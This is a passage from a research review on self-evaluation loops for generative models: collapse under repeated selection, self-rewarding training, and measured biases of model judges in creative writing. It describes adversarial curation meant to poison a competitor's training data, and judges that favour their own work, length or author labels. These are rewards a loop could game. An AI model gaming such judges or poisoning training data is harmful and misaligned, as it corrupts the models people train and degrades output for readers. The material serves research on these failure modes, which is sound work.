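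The 60% figure could mean that six in ten readers prefer A and the rest prefer B. A magazine serving all of them might publish both styles, but the loop ends up producing only A. The benefit is small, even if readers agree with the judge exactly. When readers compare stories from the final model with stories from the original, half of the comparisons are between two stories in style A, and the final model wins half of those. In the other half, it wins 60% of the time. The final model therefore wins only 55% of all comparisons.

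In this example, the judge's taste never changes, but the model's output narrows until it produces only one style. That stable outcome is good only if the model should never use the other style.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers used a reward to select 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the outputs became almost entirely aeroplanes over ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward did not specify a class, but the shares of the ten classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A rubric based only on "polish"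 could narrow fiction in the same way if stories look polished more easily in some genres than in others.

The theorem assumes that each model reproduces the winners perfectly, without the sampling and training errors of real models. It also covers only outputs the first model can already produce, so it does not apply to a loop that discovers a new style. As K becomes very large, the update multiplies each output's probability by e^(r(x)) and rescales. After t rounds, the result is the same as one round of ordinary preference training that maximises reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t against the original model. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

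### Adding outside data or a second taste

Mixing unselected reference data into every round stops the model from collapsing completely. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r is still higher in the end than in the reference data. The model also stays within a fixed KL divergence of that data if the reference share is large enough. In the two-style example, if the reference data contains equal numbers of A and B, the share of A settles where the effects of selection and the reference data balance.

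| Reference data in each round | Final share of A |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |

Even 1% reference data keeps style B from vanishing, but preserving roughly the original balance takes much more. In the CIFAR-10 experiment on classifier confidence, reference data made up two-thirds of the training mixture. The shares of the ten classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

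The reference data can be human work or saved outputs from the first model. Saved outputs can preserve the first model's range of styles but, unlike human work, cannot correct its faults.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theorem to judges with varying preferences and find that, without reference data, the outcome can be extremely sensitive to small changes in reward. If the judge is indifferent between A and B, their shares stay at 50% each. If A wins 50.1% of mixed pairs, it eventually takes over, and if it wins 49.9%, B does. A small change to the judge's prompt could therefore reverse the result of a long enough loop.

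They prove that the loop converges to one stable mixture when the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the group size. The threshold is half for pairs and 87.5% for groups of eight. Meeting it is not always necessary. In the two-style example, any positive share of reference data is enough.

Variety can also survive without reference data if the loop applies more than one taste. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that picks one of two reward functions, each representing a taste, at random for each selection. It proves that the model keeps producing outputs that suit each taste, in proportions close to how often the loop uses it. The proof requires that the two tastes favour clearly different outputs, that both kinds exist at the start, and that outputs suiting neither become rarer in every round. The simplest form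 of the result also assumes that the loop makes each selection from a very large group of outputs.

Whether both styles survive can depend on the size of the group. Suppose the loop selects with two tastes. The first, used for 60% of selections, always picks a story in style A if the group contains one, and the second does the same for style B. With pairs, A wins 60% of mixed comparisons, so the update is the same as before and B disappears. With groups of three, A settles at 80% of stories. With groups of eight, it settles at about 61%, close to the first taste's share of selections, because almost every group contains both styles.

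When a single judge noisily prefers A 60% of the time, larger groups have the opposite effect. With very large groups, A passes 95% in 8 rounds instead of 14. To predict whether larger groups would protect B, a researcher therefore needs to know whether A's 60% win rate in pairs comes from two distinct tastes or one inconsistent one. Giving one model two rubrics might provide two tastes, but only if the rubrics lead it to pick clearly different stories.

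A second taste can also work against the first. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's next model trains on them. The expected change in users' reward has two parts. One is proportional to the variance of that reward and always helps. The other is proportional to the covariance between users' reward and the adversary's. Users' reward still rises if the covariance is positive, but may fall or oscillate if it is negative.

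In the two-style example, suppose users prefer A 60% of the time, but an adversary makes some of the selections and always picks B. Once the adversary makes more than one-sixth of the selections, A wins fewer than half of all mixed pairs, and B eventually takes over. When users' preferences are mild, a fairly small minority with a strong opposing preference can decide the outcome.

Wei and Zhang also show that real data alone is not a sufficient defence, because a negative covariance can still pull users' reward below its level in that data. If the adversary makes 30% of the selections and half of each training set is balanced reference data, A settles at about 46%, so the reference data limits the damage but does not restore the users' preference.

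A self-evaluation loop can have the same problem without an adversary. Its judge might reward plot structure in most comparisons and length in the rest. If longer stories tend to be better, rewarding length does little harm, but if they tend to be worse, it has the same effect as the hostile selections. This relationship can also reverse during training, since lengthening a very short story may improve it but lengthening a long one may not.

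### When the model's taste changes with its writing

When the judge is updated in every round, no single reward describes the whole loop. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version in which the model's reward for an output is the log-probability of producing it, log p(y). The model therefore prefers whatever it was already most likely to write, and any change in its output probabilities also changes its taste.

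Each round finds a new distribution that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The solution to any problem of this form is the current distribution multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the reward is log p(y), and e^(log p(y)/β) is just p(y)^(1/β). The new distribution is therefore

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · p(y)^(1/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β).

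The exponent is above 1 for every positive β, so each round makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less likely. With β = 1, the update squares every probability and rescales. For a model that writes three styles with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the shares after one round.

| Round | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
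|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

This narrowing accelerates because the preference grows stronger. A fixed judge that compares large groups multiplies the odds of one style against another by the same factor every round, whereas the squaring update squares those odds. With squaring, two styles that start at 51% and 49% reach 99.4% and 0.6% in seven rounds.

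If a fixed judge prefers a rare style in 60% of pairs, that style grows from 1% of the output to more than half in 25 rounds. Under the squaring update, a style with a 1% share falls to about 0.01% in a single round if one other style makes up the remaining 99%. The rare style's quality makes no difference, because the model rewards only how common a style is. In this idealised loop, the ranking of styles never changes and the model's initial preferences become more extreme.

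Fu and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why self-reward training succeeds. Their main theorem concerns the share of prompts for which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. Apart from logarithmic factors, this share is at most of the order

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of training examples in each round and T is the number of rounds. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the best and second-best answers, and c is the lowest probability of any top answer. The initial condition number κ₀ is the average reciprocal of the top answer's probability. More examples shrink the whole bound, and more rounds shrink the part that depends on κ₀.

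A good result under this theorem is a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer per prompt. If each style in the three-style example is treated as an answer, the condition number falls from 2 to 1.52 after one round and 1.16 after two. It reaches its minimum of 1 when only one style is left. Because losing variety makes the number smaller, an upper limit on it cannot prevent that kind of collapse, although Fu and colleagues describe controlling the number as a safeguard against model collapse.

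The guarantee concerns the model's agreement with itself, not outside quality. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", and their single-round proof measures performance by the log-probability that the earlier model gives to the new model's answers. They also find that the influence of the initial model fades exponentially, but this applies only to the effect of how uncertain the initial model was. In the idealised update, the initial model still determines which answer wins, however many rounds follow.

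The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The set of models that training can produce includes the ideal solution to each round's problem.
- Every prompt has a unique most likely answer, with a margin of at least γ over the next one.
- The most likely answer to every prompt has a probability of at least c in every round.
- β is at most of the order of 1/√n.

The assumption about c already guarantees part of the theorem's result. Because every top answer has a probability of at least c, the condition number can never exceed 1/c, whatever the training does. The assumption about β requires it to be so small that it barely restrains the training. With 10,000 examples, β is around 0.01, which raises the distribution to about the 101st power. After one round, the three-style model would write almost entirely in the first style.

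The bound is too loose to be useful for long creative texts. Suppose a model writes stories of 500 tokens, and its most likely next token never has a probability above 0.9. Its most likely story then has a probability of at most 0.9^500, or about 10⁻²³, so c can be no larger. The bound would fall below 100% only with roughly 10²³ training examples per round. Fu and colleagues also assume that all outputs have the same length. A real loop that compared stories of different lengths by total log-probability would tend to favour short ones, because each extra token usually lowers the total.

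The theory makes more sense for questions with one correct answer. If the model's most likely answer is usually correct, concentrating on it improves accuracy, and losing the alternatives does no harm. There is no similar reason to think the most probable story is the best one, and a reader who wanted several different stories would be worse off.

Most real loops are less extreme than this one. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, scores its answers against a written rubric, so it can rate an unusual answer above a common one. Its preferences could therefore drift in ways the idealised update does not allow. Such a loop would narrow faster if the model's scores more strongly favoured what it already tends to write.

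The outcome also depends on which model the KL penalty is measured from. Fu and colleagues use the current model, so the reference changes every round and the penalty never limits the total change. If the penalty is instead measured from the original model p₀, the update becomes p′(y) ∝ p₀(y)·p(y)^(1/β). With β = 2, the exponent on the original distribution rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The three styles then settle at about 66%, 24% and 11% instead of narrowing further. With β at or below 1, the penalty is too weak to stop the model from ending up with a single style.

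## Measurements of models as judges of creative work

The outcome of a self-evaluation loop depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the quality of the writing, whether the judge favours writing like its own, and whether its preferences change during training. Researchers can measure all three without running a loop, by asking models to judge finished texts.

### Agreement with readers

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts written by twenty language models, two-thirds in English and one-third in Chinese. Expert annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Guessing would agree with the experts on 50% of pairs. On average, fourteen general-purpose models agreed with them on 53.9%, and seven reward models on 58.2%.

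Individual judges varied widely around these averages. On the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with the experts 68.7% of the time and OpenAI's o3 only 48.1%. With 1,200 pairs, random guessing would rarely score more than three points above or below 50%, so Doubao's choices clearly reflect some of the experts' taste, while o3's show no sign of it. Among the reward models, the four that only output a score averaged 52.7%, though this figure is approximate because the English results for two of them are identical in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The best judge, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning before choosing and reached 81.8% in English. *Beyond Correctness* attributes this score to the reasoning, but two similar models scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, and general-purpose models that reason at length did no better than the others.

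Accuracy also depends on genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts on 80% of English poetry pairs and 35% of script pairs. Thirteen of the 14 general-purpose models did worse than guessing on English scripts, and their average accuracy was about 32%. The percentages imply that there were only about 23 script pairs, and every model judged the same ones, so an unusual sample could have lowered all their scores. If the result holds for other scripts, a loop that used one of these judges to select scripts would make them worse by the experts' standard.

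Models do better at judging stories written by people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from prompts and vote on them. The right answer is the story with clearly more upvotes. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers only used pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the winner 73% of the time, while small open-weight models managed 56 to 60%. Judges that the researchers trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%, but a judge trained to write out its reasons first reached only 72%.

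The trained judge was much less useful on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the judge's top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories. People preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 64 drafts are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the judge's score. If readers always recognised the better story, a correlation of only about 0.05 between score and quality would produce this result. Readers are inconsistent, so the true correlation is probably higher, but still likely far below what 78% accuracy on Reddit stories would suggest. The same judge also scored between 47% and 54% on four of five other writing benchmarks, most of them based on AI text. A judge in a self-evaluation loop has the harder task of distinguishing several drafts by one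 model.

Absolute scores can be even less informative than choices between pairs. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared how people and a model judge rated 100 human stories and 100 AI stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. Neither the people nor the model was told who had written each story. People found the two sets about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The model gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value.

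A self-reward loop could learn nothing from identical scores. In the design by Yuan and colleagues, four answers that all score 5 produce no training pair.

The model's scores for the human stories varied more, but agreed only weakly with people's scores. Rank correlations ranged from 0.01 for surprise to 0.31 for elaboration, with 0.23 for overall creativity. The criteria behind the creativity ratings also seem to differ. People's creativity ratings correlated with their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, whereas the model's were unrelated to its ratings for surprise and most closely related to those for elaboration. A writing model trained to maximise these scores would probably learn to add detail.

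Most of these results come from models that are now at least a generation old. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, slightly above the 0.57 between experts, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43. The study tested research ideas rather than fiction, but its results suggest that the strongest current judges would do better than the older benchmark figures indicate.

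### One taste or many

These benchmarks treat a group's choice as the right answer. In the discussion of *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against this. People's tastes differ, he (Gwern) argues, so a judge trained on pooled ratings learns the lowest common denominator: "A suit cut to fit all may wind up fitting none". The problem should be worst when a developer is looking for the one outstanding text in 10,000, because the texts with the highest average scores are not the ones that any particular reader would love most.

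A calculation supports the point about hard selection. Suppose half of the variation in how much a reader likes a story comes from taste shared by all readers and half from the reader's own taste. If a judge measures the shared part perfectly and picks the best of 16 drafts, the reader will like the result about as much as their own favourite of 6 drafts. If the judge picks from 10,000 drafts, the result is only as good for this reader as their own favourite of about 200. The share of the judge's effort wasted on this reader therefore grows with the number of drafts.

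There is evidence that readers share a good deal of taste and that models can learn it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million real judgments, including upvotes, magazine selections and prizes, of 2.8 million texts. For stories on r/WritingPrompts, a model trained directly on the texts and votes ranked a popular story above an unpopular one about 79% of the time. Correcting for features unrelated to quality would lower this to about 73%. If readers' tastes had nothing in common, no model could do better than 50%. Fein and colleagues add that psychologists have long found high agreement among expert readers who rank prose and poetry.

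The study by Spangher and colleagues shows that shared taste exists, but it doesn't measure how much taste is personal. Its method groups personal preference with random noise, and upvote totals cannot separate the two. The results are therefore compatible with Gwern's claim that a large part of what readers value is missing.

Spangher and colleagues also found that people cannot easily put all of their shared taste into words. A second model, which relied on scores for explicit criteria such as rhythm and tension, ranked the Reddit stories correctly about 67% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the second model's gain over guessing was 57% of the first model's. For stories on best-of lists, the criteria captured all of the first model's gain. A judge with a written rubric may therefore miss much of what makes a story popular with a crowd, even if it applies the rubric perfectly.

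Taste may also vary more between groups than within them. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) modelled the preferences of 101 readers using 17 measurable features of the texts they had rated. The readers fell into two clusters. One included most lay readers and gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other included most experts and gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course. This split would explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite.

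The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. The lay readers and the experts rated different collections of texts, so the clusters might partly reflect differences between the texts. The method also measures how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader likes it, so a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could end up in the same cluster.

The dispute matters for a self-evaluation loop even if the judge is accurate, because a benchmark based on average taste will not show the loss of styles that only a minority of readers love. One participant in the discussion with Gwern proposed training a reviewer model to judge a work from several aesthetic viewpoints. Those viewpoints could supply the separate tastes that, in theory, preserve several styles. Gwern answered that this would help only to the extent that the viewpoints represent real individuals.

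### Favouring one's own writing

A model may give its own stories high scores because it recognises and favours them. It may also give high scores to any text that is predictable to it, which its own text usually is. If the prompt says who wrote the story, that may affect the score. The stories may also be better than the alternatives. These explanations have different consequences. For example, if the high scores come only from author labels, a developer can solve the problem by leaving the labels out.

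The evidence on why models favour their own text is mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier studies. One found that models better at recognising their own text favour it more. Another attributed the effect to predictability, and the third attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer was better.

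Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence story constraints and asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, with the source of each selection hidden. Each model's choices were recognisable, and a simple classifier identified the right model about half of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

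Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. After this, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

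Individual judges could still favour or penalise their own work despite that average. An analysis that included all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them put its standard deviation at about 0.4 to 0.6 points, depending on the criterion. A self-evaluation loop usually has one judge, so that judge's bias matters more to the developer than the average across models.

Chae and colleagues also take their result as evidence against the predictability explanation, since a model's own selections should have been familiar to it. This inference seems too strong. Every selection consisted of sentences from the same fixed list, so a judge had little reason to find the wording of its own selections more predictable. The experiment shows that blind self-preference can disappear when models don't write the text, which we would also expect if the predictability explanation were correct.

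In the blind ratings by Tutone and colleagues, the judge tended to rate a story higher on all 11 dimensions, even novelty and originality, when the text was easier for it to predict. People showed the same tendency weakly on most dimensions, so part of the judge's preference may be reasonable. Five different models wrote the AI stories, so the judge's high scores for them are not strictly self-preference.

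#### What author labels do

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its ratings for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

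Labelling a text as written by a person or a machine has an even larger effect, in favour of texts labelled as human. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one short anecdote in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two versions matched a style better, and each person judged five styles.

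| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Without labels, the models in this study had no preference for AI writing, unlike the judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues. The two results might differ because the human writing in this study was by Queneau, a celebrated author, while the other study used stories from an online forum.

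The models' stated standards changed along with their choices. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Models still chose GPT-4's version 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 29% when it was labelled correctly. In the science fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when they were labelled as his and dismissed them as excessive when they were labelled as an AI's.

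A second study by Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. When both explanations appealed to how well the texts followed the rules of the style, the model switched which text it favoured on that criterion in 30% of cases. When both appealed to clarity, it switched in only 9%. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of its taste, because the judge can use the same criterion to support either text.

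These label effects are compatible. Models rated work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, and they preferred work labelled as human to work labelled as AI. Neither study compared "your own" with "human-written". In a revision loop, the conversation often shows that the model wrote the draft, whereas in self-reward training the judge can read each draft with no indication of its source.

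#### Why checkable revisions give a different result

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They used instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word or writing only in capital letters. When a model's draft broke an instruction, they found a small edit that corrected the error without breaking another instruction. They then asked the model, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and put the same question to a model that had not written the draft.

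Across 85 drafts by four models, the models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own drafts, while outside models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a rejection rate 12.9 points lower for the models' own drafts to one 2.7 points higher. The results show no sign that the models defended their own work, but the comparison is imprecise because the outside models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they were judging.

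This does not conflict with the evidence of self-preference in creative writing, because the task is different. A model told to write in capitals can see when its draft doesn't. Its liking for the draft's style hardly matters, since the edit changes very little and the instruction determines what is correct. When a model chooses between two endings for a story, it has only its preferences to go on, so any fondness for its own way of writing can decide the outcome. Guey and Bougault say they would expect the bias to be strongest in open-ended revision of style, and they cite earlier work in which self-preference grew over repeated revisions.

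Even in this experiment, quality sometimes depended on things the program could not check. One model rejected a correction that added the required name to its limerick because the change ruined the rhyme scheme. The program counted this as rejecting a valid correction, but a reader might well agree with the model.

### How training changes a judge

All of these studies test finished models, so they cannot show whether a judge's taste changes as its weights change. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of models through training to find out. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable. The paper tested whether it also makes the model prefer predictable writing, in which case the judge would reward the same fault that the writer has developed.

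The families were OLMo-2 and Zephyr, both with 7 billion parameters. Each has a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and an SFT version further trained with DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The seven models each wrote 20 very short stories per prompt for ten prompts, which gave 1,389 usable stories.

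#### The writing became more predictable

To measure predictability, Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each story to another language model and recorded the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The surprise score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower score means a more predictable story. If the reading model gave every token a probability of 1/8, the score would be ln 8, or about 2.08. The reading model also saw the writing prompt, because without it the first few words of any story are hard to predict, which makes short stories look more original than they are.

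A base model from the other family gave Zephyr's stories an average surprise score of 2.105 before post-training and 1.581 after SFT, a drop of 25%. This means the typical probability of each token rose from about 12% to 21%. OLMo-2's stories became 7 to 9% less surprising. In both families, almost all of the change came with SFT, and DPO did not make the stories any more predictable to the outside model. However, the fully trained model of each family assigned higher probability to its own family's stories after SFT and again after DPO, for all ten prompts.

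#### The preference for predictable stories barely moved

Each of the seven models then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, 20 per prompt. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and recorded the probability the judge gave each answer. They then estimated how this probability changed with the difference in surprise score, holding the difference in length constant.

When asked which story was "better", OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable one by about 2.3 percentage points for an average pair, and the final model favoured it by about 2.8 points. Zephyr's preference for the less predictable story grew from 0.8 to 2.5 points. No trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one point.

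The data are also consistent with a somewhat larger change. The 95% upper bound on the growth is 2.7 points for an average pair, enough to double OLMo-2's original lean, and about 5 points for pairs with an unusually large difference in predictability. These bounds come from only ten prompts, and Nik Khah and Bahreini warn that their method can understate the uncertainty with so few.

The results are also hard to interpret because the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training. Later stories were usually more predictable, so a judge that preferred them for another reason would appear to prefer predictability. When the researchers adjusted for training stage on a subset of longer stories, some estimates changed sign. They conclude only that they did not detect the predicted change, and make no claim about whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories.

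The two researchers tried to produce pairs of stories from a single model that differed in predictability but not in quality, and could not. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story had no effect on predictability. Raising the sampling temperature made the stories less predictable, but they contradicted themselves. When the researchers compared eight sample pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one six times. A model that mildly prefers predictable stories may therefore be judging well, at least when the stories come from models of this size.

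#### Other habits did change

Before trusting any judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story in 60 such pairs. The pass mark was 80%.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47% | 97% |
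| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed when the question was about creativity. Most of them answered "A" whichever story came first, but Zephyr after SFT confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. The same judges passed when one word in the prompt was changed to ask which story was better.

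Training also made the judges more sensitive to length and display order. When asked which story was more creative, both families increasingly favoured longer ones. The length coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.108 for OLMo-2 and from 0.121 to 0.202 for Zephyr. With natural logarithms, Zephyr's increase means that doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points, up from 8. When asked which story was better, Zephyr again increasingly favoured longer stories, but OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones grew stronger. On the creativity question, the average disagreement between the two display orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

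These judges' taste for predictability was nearly constant, but their reactions to length, position and the word "creative" changed a great deal. A developer who wanted a steady judge would therefore need to track more than one preference.

#### How far this applies to self-evaluation loops

The results differ greatly from the idealised loop of Fu and colleagues, in which a model's reward for a text is its log-probability of writing that text. For a story of 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.4 per token in surprise score adds up to 80 units of log-probability, so a judge using that reward would pick the more predictable story almost every time. The preference that Nik Khah and Bahreini measured was two or three percentage points, so a model's writing can become much more predictable without a matching change in its judgments.

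A small preference could still matter if a loop repeated it often enough. In the two-style example from the theory of repeated selection, a judge that prefers one style 52.6% of the time would raise that style's share of the output from 50% to 95% in about 57 rounds. A preference of that size is about the largest estimated for OLMo-2's base model on an average pair.

No judge read stories by its own family, so the experiment does not test self-preference. The two families also went through ordinary post-training, which did not use the models' verdicts on stories. In self-reward training with an updated judge, by contrast, a growing preference for length would produce longer stories for the next round of judging. Testing whether taste stays as steady under those conditions requires training a model on its own verdicts.

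## Experiments without training: choosing and revising one's own work

A model's weights don't change when it chooses among its drafts or revises one, so these experiments show what self-evaluation does before training can change the writer or the judge. Models can pick out their better stories, at least as judged by another model. Repeated revision often settles within a few rounds, but in some experiments the model's own scores kept rising while human readers saw no improvement.

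### Choosing among drafts

Motwani and colleagues tested self-selection in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B without training them further. Each model wrote n stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story with the most wins. Choosing among 16 stories required 120 comparisons. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others that the researchers had set aside for the same prompt. The chosen story won more than half the time even when n was 2. Its win rate rose with n, and the 8B model gained more than the 4B model at every n.

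A weakness that GPT-5.2 shares with the Qwen models, such as a liking for ornate description, would count as good judgment in this test.

Motwani and colleagues also show when selection stops working. When a judge chooses between two drafts, the expected gain in quality is μν. μ is the average difference in quality between the two drafts, and ν is the judge's chance of picking the better one, weighted towards pairs with larger differences, minus one half. If two drafts typically differ by 20 points out of 100 and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, choosing gains 20 × 0.1 = 2 points, whereas a perfect judge would gain 10. The gain is zero if all drafts are equally good or the judge is guessing, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft.

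An earlier study found much less benefit from self-selection. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested models from Phi-3-mini to GPT-4-turbo on mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. Each model answered a question several times, then chose the answer it judged best from a list of its answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers drawn at random from the same list.

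Failing to find a benefit does not show that there is none. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo and LLaMA-3-70B, had small positive differences on nearly every task. Both significant results came from the general-knowledge test, which had 17,944 questions, so small gains were easier to detect there than on the 160 instruction-following questions. The scoring also slightly disadvantaged the judges, because a reply in the wrong format received the score of the model's worst answer.

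The formula suggests why stories might give a different result. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, exactly one of two answers will be correct only 18% of the time. Always choosing the correct answer in those cases would raise accuracy by 9 percentage points, and choosing it 60% of the time would raise accuracy by 1.8 points. Two stories nearly always differ somewhat in quality, so selection can help more often. A model that gets a fact wrong may also lack the knowledge to recognise the right answer, whereas many of a story's faults are visible in the text.

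However, choosing from more drafts can make a model's scores less trustworthy. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had three open-weight models translate Yoruba sentences into English and score their own translations from −25 to 0. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the translation's true quality, which they mostly estimated with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. The table shows the self-bias for the translation each model ranked highest.

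| Translations to choose from | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Selection favours overrated drafts, so even an impartial judge would show some of this increase. The first row involves no selection, so it is better evidence that the models overrated their own translations. It doesn't show whether they would have overrated another system's translations as much.

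### Revision as a repeated function

A revision loop applies the same function R to the latest text in each round, so a text V becomes R(V), then R(R(V)), and so on. A text that R leaves unchanged is a fixed point. At temperature zero, the model always takes its most probable next token, which should make R deterministic. There are only finitely many texts below a given length, so a deterministic loop with a length limit must eventually repeat itself, either at a fixed point or in a cycle of several texts. We can't predict from mathematics alone how soon this happens or whether the final text is any good.

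In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. They measured the change in each round by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next (the edit distance) and dividing by the length of the longer version.

| | Temperature zero | Default temperature |
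|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with at least one unchanged round | 100% | 94% |
| Average number of rounds before the first one | 2.60 | 4.66 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 92% | 56% |
| Average change in the tenth round | 0.03% | 0.55% |

At temperature zero, the average change in the first round was 5.9%. Fifteen abstracts from 2020, before language models were common writing aids, followed a similar pattern and took three rounds on average to reach a fixed point.

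At the default temperature, the average change after t earlier rounds closely followed the curve

0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

The exponential part of the curve shrinks by about 60% each round, and the constant represents small edits that continue indefinitely. For an abstract of 1,500 characters, the curve predicts changes of about 98 characters in the first round, 45 in the second and 24 in the third, eventually falling to 10 or 11 per round.

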